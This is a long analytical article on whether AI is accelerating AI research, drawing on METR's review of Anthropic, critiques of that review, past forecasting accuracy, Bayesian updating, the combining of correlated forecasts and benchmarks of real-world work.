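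Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster too, though he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

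METR is somewhat independent of the companies it studies. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

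The factor of two matters because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires progress to be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

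METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the point of dramatic acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had reached that point, based on its current pace and what it expects of its next models. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it has reasons to advertise fast progress, but the statement also exposes it to demands that it keep its safety promises.

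### How much more research a doubling requires

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. She points out that AI must make researchers far more than twice as fast to double overall progress.

Her argument starts from effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Write g(C) for the growth rate of compute and g(A) for that of algorithms. Doubling the total means that algorithms must grow at

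2 · [g(C) + g(A)] − g(C) = g(C) + 2 · g(A).

That is 2 + g(C)/g(A) times their old rate. Cotra estimates this factor at about 2.5 to 3. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold, as in the estimates above, the factor is 3.1.

Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, and that this compute keeps growing at its old rate. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the effort takes nine times as much labour. Because AI's share of the acceleration is uncertain, she uses a factor of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which implies a factor of 4 to 9 for labour.

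Even that would start the faster pace but not sustain it. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at much the same rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that researchers at Anthropic may now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. She means each person would do ten days' work in a day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people, because large teams lose time to coordination.

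Cotra's figure of ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because she derived her figure from the doubling in the rate of progress and from assumptions about research. If progress had sped up only 1.4 times and AI were the sole cause, the same steps would give an initial rise in labour of about 3.4-fold. This calculation assumes that compute grows fourfold and that algorithms were growing 3.5-fold before the acceleration, so they would have to grow 1.8 times as fast.

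In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people draw from the study. He finds the evidence strong for the first, that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had thought. He has changed his mind only moderately about the second, that progress will keep accelerating after that point even if compute stops growing.

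He divides the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now considers the first link much stronger than before, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour.

Compute could limit the second link. Some economists have argued that extra labour achieves little without more compute for experiments. Davidson thinks the recent doubling rules out the strictest versions of this view, but doesn't rule out experiments becoming the main limit somewhat later. Some algorithms might also work only in larger models, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs.

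For the third link, Davidson notes that progress in 2025 became easier for reasons unrelated to AI's help, such as the success of training models through practice. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should therefore conclude that research effort is more productive than it seemed. Davidson argues that anyone who believes progress has sped up has to accept that at least one link is stronger than they thought. But if spending on research rose faster than before, progress could accelerate even if no link is stronger.

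### Did progress really double?

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how analysts treat the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models in the comparison lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, part of its speed would disappear once it took the lead.

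Public models' ECI scores also suggest a smaller acceleration at the frontier. The best score rose by 19 points in the past year, about 1.4 times Epoch's trend of 14 points a year. This is a rough comparison of two record-setting models and excludes unreleased ones, but it is a better guide to the frontier than the progress of a company that started behind.

The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, using a different method. The Claude Mythos models came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. 80,000 Hours reports that after allowing for that jump, the remaining scores rise only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's finding about compute doesn't fully resolve this objection, because compute can grow at a steady average rate but in large steps, and a step near the end of the record makes the trend line look steeper.

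The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR reports that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but outsiders can't check that evidence. They can only partly test the result, using public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli ran such a test expecting to cast doubt on the result, but it convinced him that the result was right.

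### Was AI the cause?

Even if Anthropic's pace did double, something other than AI's help could explain it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's running page of notes begun in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's models accounted for the frontier's acceleration in 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same amount, so this could be the same advance arriving a year later.

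On this account, each company sped up once, and the frontier seemed to accelerate twice because OpenAI led it after the first break and Anthropic led it after the second. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 break, since they were too weak then to do much research.

This objection also weakens the argument that a single breakthrough couldn't have kept Anthropic's progress fast for a year. OpenAI's faster pace continued long after reasoning training began, at first without much help from AI. METR accepts that other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It claims that AI has since become the main cause, but most of its reasons for that are redacted.

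The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano look at what companies put into research. According to Naam's summary, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's confident claim, which concerns only compute for training, because companies can also spend more on experiments, data or staff.

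The two explanations may overlap. When a company pays to run thousands of AI agents on research problems, an economist can count the bill as higher spending, and METR can count the agents' work as help from AI. If each dollar buys more research because the agents are better, AI is speeding up its own development, but if the company is only spending more dollars, progress will slow when its budget stops growing so fast.

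Imas and Garicano therefore weaken the case that AI caused most of the acceleration, but they don't show that it contributed little. AI almost certainly speeds up some research at Anthropic. The public evidence isn't enough to determine whether it accounts for 80% of the acceleration or a much smaller share.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam has a different objection, based on what AI does inside AI companies. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures on how often its AI completed internal research tasks of various lengths, and in November it extended and revised them. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini Argon.

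Naam uses these figures to derive an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company reports, to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI used. This adjustment makes AI look more capable, and he finds that the uncertainty in it doesn't change his overall conclusions much. Because of the adjustment, the gap between the two time horizons is only weak evidence of which company's AI is better.

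Task lengths estimated from ECI scores and METR's tasks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine and six hours, respectively, at 80% success. The original *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of rapid progress, overestimates the real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, and an expert in the field may need as little as a tenth of their time. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold. The rest could arise because real work is messier, with vague instructions and no program to mark the answer.

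If the gap stayed constant, it would delay AI's effect on research but not prevent it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's claim about how fast the horizon is growing therefore matters more than his claim about how long it is. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the gap is widening.

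Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and the Google chart covers only one period. The mix of tasks may also have changed. As models improve, researchers are likely to give them harder and vaguer problems, which would lower the measured success rate even if AI got better at every kind of task. Benchmark results are biased upward, because benchmark makers choose problems that a computer can grade. Naam's data are closer than benchmarks to the work that the feedback loop depends on.

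AI can usefully speed up research even if it can reliably complete only short tasks. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours, AI gets it right half the time, and checking the result takes ten minutes. If the researcher redoes the failures by hand, the average time falls from 120 minutes to 70, a 1.7-fold speed-up, even though the AI is far from 80% reliable.

A tenfold speed-up is much harder to reconcile with such figures, because in the same arrangement AI would have to succeed on more than 90% of the work and researchers could spend hardly any time checking it. Researchers can do better if a quick test shows which of many attempts has worked, and Anthropic's models may be better than those at OpenAI and Google. Still, Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI makes researchers in general ten times as productive.

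They give less reason to doubt that AI speeds up research at all. The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress, since METR's doubling refers to well-defined tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, METR replies that such tests can also err in the other direction. AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

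### Who changed their forecasts

METR's study changed the minds of several people who had expected AI to speed up research less. Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier estimates of doubling times appear above, now says he was seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up research in 2026. He says the study greatly raised his estimate of the chance of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build it within the next year at about one in three.

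Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This result applies to the strong loop in the table above and does not show how likely that loop is.

The AI Futures Project's original scenario placed a comparable speed-up of AI research in early 2027, so METR's result would put the world a few months ahead of it. The project's leaders have since updated their forecasts, and Naam reports that they still project an explosion fairly soon. He thinks they should forecast slower progress, because the task lengths in their scenario are so far from those inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario can therefore look too slow or much too fast, depending on whether it is compared with the pace of benchmark progress or the length of real tasks.

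The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects faster AI progress, mainly because of AI's advance in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dated 13 November, he predicts that AI will equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He assumes that the advance in mathematics will carry over to AI research, but this is uncertain for the parts of AI research that are hard to check.

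In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on 27 November, AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040.

These forecasts concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | AI companies build superintelligence | Within a year | About 33% |
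| Greenblatt | Superintelligence | Within one to two years | Much higher than before, no figure |
| Patel | AI equals the best AI researchers | Within about two years | Expected, no figure |
| Patel | AI equals the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expected, no figure |
| Erdil | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

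Patel's first prediction could come true without an explosion. AI that equals the best researchers would supply a lot of labour, but progress might still slow if experiments needed more compute than companies had. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher able to advance the field. That goal also concerns when the loop starts, not how strong it would be.

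Erdil's two numbers are compatible, because a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 leaves an 80% chance that none happens by then, and most of the remaining probability can lie in the 2030s or later. Shlegeris gives a one in three chance to a single year, while Erdil gives one in five to roughly two years, so they disagree by much more than the two probabilities alone imply. Still, they differ less than their reputations for optimism and caution about timing might suggest, since both consider a very fast rise possible and neither considers it likely in the period he names.

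## How should these forecasts be weighed and combined?

The forecasters quoted so far disagree, and several have been wrong about AI before. Enough of their predictions can now be checked to show who erred in which direction, which helps in deciding how much weight to give their next ones.

### The record since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it.

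| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
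| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none of any size yet | None of any size yet |

Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts were above the average of his fellow forecasters, so most of them missed by more than the table shows. He traces his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by a fixed number of points at each step, rather than to multiply. If a model's score goes from 2% to 4%, four more doublings would take it to 64%, but four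 more gains of two points would take it only to 12%.

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. But if the same factor of up to three applied to a promise for five years from now, the wait could be 15 years. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered an extreme scenario, was more accurate. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, and its revenue forecast was too low.

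Todd picked the forecasts himself, and he had argued in 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge. A more systematic test gives the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, four of them concerned AI's performance on tests and competitions:

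| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Bad luck could in principle explain this. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But fast improvement in language models drove all four. If they always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least expected one. For the experts, the two figures are about 1 in 500 and 8.6%. The true chances are probably nearer the higher figures, so bad luck is a plausible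 explanation for the experts' forecasts but a weak one for the superforecasters'.

### Errors in the other direction

Some well-known forecasts predicted much faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five forecasts by September and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so the 20% success rate doesn't represent forecasters in general.

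Another of the four misses came from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. In 2016 he predicted that radiologists would be obsolete within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that he now calls that "way early". He was wrong partly about the speed of AI and partly about hospitals, where cheaper readings led to more scans. He had also modelled the whole profession on a former student who did nothing but read scans.

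The commentator Richard Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who said AI would get much better very fast were right, but those who said it would transform the world have not been right so far. Todd's table fits this, since the cautious forecasts about GDP and employment held up. A forecaster's success in predicting benchmark results is therefore little reason to trust their forecasts about jobs.

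Predictions that AI itself would stop improving have failed so far. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, recall the 2022 claim that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was reaching diminishing returns. The time horizon of frontier models has since doubled roughly 12 times. The ceiling implied by the Wharton curve lasted only months. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, which Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" in July 2025. Todd now lists Schmidt among the few who saw that progress coming.

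This track record is less damning than it looks, because as long as a trend continues, every earlier prediction of its end is wrong by definition. In 1975, a year before the last aircraft speed record was set, someone could have compiled an equally impressive list of failed predictions that aircraft would stop getting faster.

### How much to correct for past caution

Astral Codex Ten describes two ways forecasting researchers interpret forecasters' misses on AI. Some see the misses as a single large error, because all AI capabilities tend to advance together, and think forecasters should expect things to even out later. Others think the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when the best guide is a steep trend.

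Recent misses favour the second reading. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The forecast is equivalent to a constant yearly chance of about 6%. In the summer of 2026, after four years of surprises, leading forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a solution by the end of the year. AI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that September.

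Theory also supports some correction, because a forecaster who expects to believe next year that advanced AI will arrive sooner should move the estimate now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) notes that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. But in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his estimate the other way, from about 2027 to about 2030.

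A fixed multiplier would not correct technology forecasts, because forecasters do not always underestimate progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated progress. The 2022 tournament's participants were also too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

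Any correction should therefore be narrow. For the next year or two of progress in mathematics and software, forecasters should start from the recent trend and go below it only with good reason. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of all participants beat simple trend extrapolation. The record gives no similar reason to raise forecasts about the economy, and it includes no general halt in AI progress that could help predict when one might come. Many forecasters have also already adjusted. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, so raising his newer forecasts again would correct for them twice.

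Being right about what drives AI progress doesn't guarantee a correct date either. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model correctly predicted that growing compute would drive progress. But its central estimate for human-level AI fell in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges about 20 years too late.

One superforecaster, writing in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), gave slow progress by 2030 a probability of 3%, while superforecasters as a group gave it 45%. He suspects that the others stuck too closely to familiar historical rates, and on software, events have so far favored his view. He also expects the American economy to grow by 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, but nothing in the record of benchmark forecasts makes that more believable. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost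 no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

### When, how high and why

"Will AI plateau?" is hard to answer because it combines the questions of when fast progress ends, how capable AI is by then, and why it ends. Each depends on different evidence.

The first step is to estimate when the rise will end. In an invented example, a forecaster gives it a 10% chance of ending in 2027. If it is still going at the start of each later year, the chance that it ends that year is 10% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 20% in 2030, when the largest developers may have run out of room to grow faster than the chip industry. The levels are based on the ECI rising from 174 by 14 points a year until the rise ends.

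| Year | Chance that the rise ends, if it has lasted until then | Overall chance that it ends in that year | ECI when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 174–188 |
| 2028 | 10% | 9% | 188–202 |
| 2029 | 15% | 12% | 202–216 |
| 2030 | 20% | 14% | 216–230 |
| Later | | 55% | Above 230 |

The total gives a 45% chance that the rise ends by 2030, but AI stays close to its current level only in the first row, which has a 10% chance. In more than half of the other cases, AI climbs at least 28 points before the rise ends. A reader who sees only the total could overestimate the chance that AI stays much the same.

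What happens after AI progress is disrupted depends on the cause. A shortage of chips would probably only slow progress, for example, while a government that had ordered a pause could lift it. Listing causes also helps forecasters notice how small risks add up. If four independent causes each have a 3% chance of ending the rise in capabilities in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 11.5%.

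### Updating on a fast year

Bayes' rule shows how new evidence should change a set of credences. For each outcome, the forecaster multiplies the credence held before the evidence (the *prior*) by the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing that evidence if the outcome is the true one. Dividing each product by their sum gives the new credence, or *posterior*:

P(outcome | evidence) = P(evidence | outcome) × P(outcome) / P(evidence)

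Suppose AI progress runs at double its usual pace for a year, and a forecaster wants to know what this implies for the next few years. The priors and likelihoods below are made up for illustration.

| Outcome | Prior | Likelihood of a doubled year | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 0.1 | 0.030 | 14% |
| Steady rise | 45% | 0.2 | 0.090 | 42% |
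| Acceleration | 15% | 0.6 | 0.090 | 42% |
| Sum | 100% | | 0.215 | 100% |

The likelihoods needn't add up to 1, because each is the probability of the same observation under a different one of the four scenarios. Only their ratios affect the result. A doubled year is 12 times as likely before an acceleration as before stagnation, so seeing one raises the odds of acceleration over stagnation from 1.5:1 to 18:1. The table has no row for a later plateau because it looks like a steady rise or an acceleration until it begins.

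A reader who distrusts the benchmark should use flatter likelihoods. For example, this reader might think there is an even chance that the score is meaningless, and that a meaningless score would show a doubling 20% of the time whatever AI was doing. Each likelihood is then the average of the old one and 0.2, which gives 0.125, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.4. A third reader trusts the benchmark but thinks that halts come without warning, so a fast year is as likely before stagnation as before a steady rise. That raises the first likelihood from 0.05 to 0.2.

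| Outcome | Prior | Trusts the benchmark | Half distrusts it | Expects no warning of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 10% | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 14% | 22% | 13% |
| Steady rise | 45% | 42% | 43% | 39% |
| Acceleration | 15% | 42% | 29% | 39% |

The third reader has a point, because investment booms often look strongest shortly before they end. A year of fast progress in the laboratory is weak evidence of whether investors will still be paying two years later. When estimating the chance of stagnation, the likelihood of seeing such a year just before stagnation matters more than whether the benchmark is sound.

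The real evidence from 2026 is also weaker than the evidence in the example. METR found a doubling at one company, while the best public scores rose only about 1.4 times as fast as the earlier trend. The prior also has to predate the evidence. Someone who uses a survey from late 2026 as a prior and then updates on 2026's progress counts that progress twice.

### Counting the same evidence once

Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra all wrote about faster AI research after METR's study of Anthropic. They reason differently but share much of their evidence, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among four people who had each studied a different company.

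Counting the same evidence more than once can badly distort a forecast. If the forecaster in the example reads three reports of the same fast year and updates only once, the credence in acceleration rises from 15% to 42%, and stagnation falls to 2%. Treating each report as new evidence would put acceleration at 89% and stagnation at 0.03%.

Statisticians measure the problem with the average correlation ρ between forecasters' errors. If n forecasts are equally accurate, averaging them reduces random error only as much as

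n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts would. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a panel of nine AI models that agreed so often in their mistakes that it was worth about two independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Even a thousand such judges would be worth only 2.3.

Forecasts of AI progress can err in the same direction for reasons beyond shared data. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and face similar incentives. This weakens their argument that earlier dates from several independent methods strengthen each other. The methods differ, but they also influence each other, because people who answer surveys read the compute models, and traders in prediction markets read the models and the surveys.

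A practical remedy is to group forecasts by their main evidence, average within each group, and then average the groups. Suppose four forecasts based on METR's time horizons put the chance of acceleration at 40%, and one based on the supply of chips puts it at 10%. A plain average of the five is 34%, while averaging by group gives 25%. The 25% figure is better if the four forecasts share their main source of error, but too low if each adds independent information. Forecasts can be averaged this way only if they cover the same event by the same date, so the economists' 39% for slow progress can't be averaged with the appliedAI Institute's 5% for its plateau.

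Adding more forecasters does not always improve a combined forecast. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared AI programs with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best programs trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 programs trailed by about 12. Some AI forecasts hardly count as separate opinions. *The copier line* describes a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Averaging does help among people of comparable skill. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant.

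It is still unclear whose forecasts should count most. Across all 38 settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but the experts did much better on the AI questions. That justifies giving AI experts more weight on the pace of AI, though the evidence comes from just four closely related questions.

A combined forecast should also show how uncertain the forecasters are. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who adopts one typical expert's range therefore leaves out half of the variance, and should make the range about 1.4 times as wide. Medians also leave out the spread of forecasts. The panel's median forecasts for AI on programming tests were low, yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters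 Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected scores of at least 60% by 2030 on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro.

### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

Hobbs and colleagues gave the OECD's four scenarios no probabilities because they found the future too uncertain. Scenarios can be useful without probabilities. The UK government used them in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* to look for policies that would work under a range of conditions. A civil servant can similarly check whether a school curriculum would still work in each scenario without knowing which is most likely.

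Sarma and colleagues would also rather have planners prepare for several plausible futures than argue about exact probabilities, much as armed forces plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that decision-makers often ignore forecasts for good reason, since a minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that to 10% or 30%.

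Yet money and staff are limited, and dividing them between scenarios requires some view of how likely each one is. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) observes that anyone who makes a decision is already forecasting implicitly. A ministry that spends its whole retraining budget on the assumption of slow progress has in effect given fast progress a low probability, but others cannot question that estimate if it isn't written down. Readers of an unweighted list may also assume that the scenarios are equally likely, whereas the OECD's experts leaned towards the two middle ones.

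Another advantage of stating probabilities is that people can check and dispute them. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* invites comments on its probabilities, and after August 2029 anyone can check whether the plateau it describes happened. One result won't prove that 5% was right or wrong, but a series of results would show whether the institute is usually too cautious.

The evidence supports a rough figure, given with a range and the reasons for it, though the OECD is right that it doesn't support a precise one. In the example above, the chance of stagnation was between 2% and 9%, depending on how much the reader trusted the benchmark and whether warning signs precede a halt. "Below 10%, if the priors are right" is much more useful to a planner than "plausible".

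### Does preparing for a rise cost nothing?

Some people argue that the odds of a plateau hardly matter, because failing to prepare for continued progress would be so much worse than preparing unnecessarily. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira write that an institution that prepares for continued progress "has lost nothing" if a plateau comes instead, while one that waits for a plateau faces larger changes with less time if progress continues. CIGI, a Canadian research institute, makes a similar argument about security in *AI National Security Scenarios* and urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

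A simple rule makes the argument easier to test. Let p be the probability of a continued rise, L the loss that preparation would prevent if the rise came, and C what the preparation costs after subtracting any benefits it brings anyway. Preparing is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If C really is zero, preparing makes sense at any probability above zero, so a forecast is needed only when C is positive. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and would prevent a loss of $250 million if capabilities rise. It is worthwhile if the chance of a rise exceeds 40%. If $60 million of the spending would pay off even with today's AI, the threshold drops to 16%. If the programme also crowds out other projects with a net benefit of $50 million, the threshold goes back up to 36%.

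C may well be close to zero for the institutions Gusev and Bernal Neira write about, universities and journals, which already receive more AI-assisted research than people can review. Better ways of checking results would be useful even if AI never improved again. But C isn't close to zero for every kind of preparation. If hospitals had acted on Hinton's prediction in 2016 and stopped training radiologists, they would now have too few, even though AI did become good at reading scans.

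Sarma and colleagues list harms that the argument tends to omit. Rules written too early can burden small firms more than large ones, hold back open-source developers and restrict AI tools that defend computer systems. They can also deter research, a loss that attracts less attention than an accident because nobody sees the work that was never started. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument sets no clear limit on safety spending, since a remote catastrophe can justify almost any increase.

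Warnings can do harm. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who announced that human-level AI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity and made governments eager to acquire the technology. The warnings' contribution is hard to measure because the companies were making the same promises to investors. But a forecast can change what it predicts, and a calculation that assumes preparation does no harm leaves this out.

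The argument from unequal costs is strongest for measures that are cheap, useful at AI's current level and slow to build. Sarma and colleagues include the ability to test dangerous AI systems among these, and recommend that security policy assume the earlier of the plausible dates. They would wait for observed effects, such as layoffs and falling wages, before adjusting jobs policy, provided governments have already set up unemployment insurance and retraining, which takes years.

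They suggest agreeing now on the signs that would justify costly measures that would be wasted if AI capabilities plateaued. Their examples include AI that completes several-week software projects without help and AI that automates more than half of AI research. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about one working week, and by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish. Neither sign has appeared yet, but both could in 2027 if progress continues at its 2026 pace.

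## How well does today's AI do real work?

If AI stopped improving today, firms and public bodies could still use Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and similar models. Their contribution would depend on how much paid work they can do to the standard a client or employer accepts. Several research groups have tested this with tasks taken from real jobs. The best scores range from 3% to about 50%, depending on what the AI receives at the start and what counts as finished.

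### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work from 44 occupations, all done mostly on computers, in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's own product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public.

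Today's models should do better than that. OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but that gain doesn't show how either model compares with professionals.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects span 23 fields, took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid freelancer delivered.

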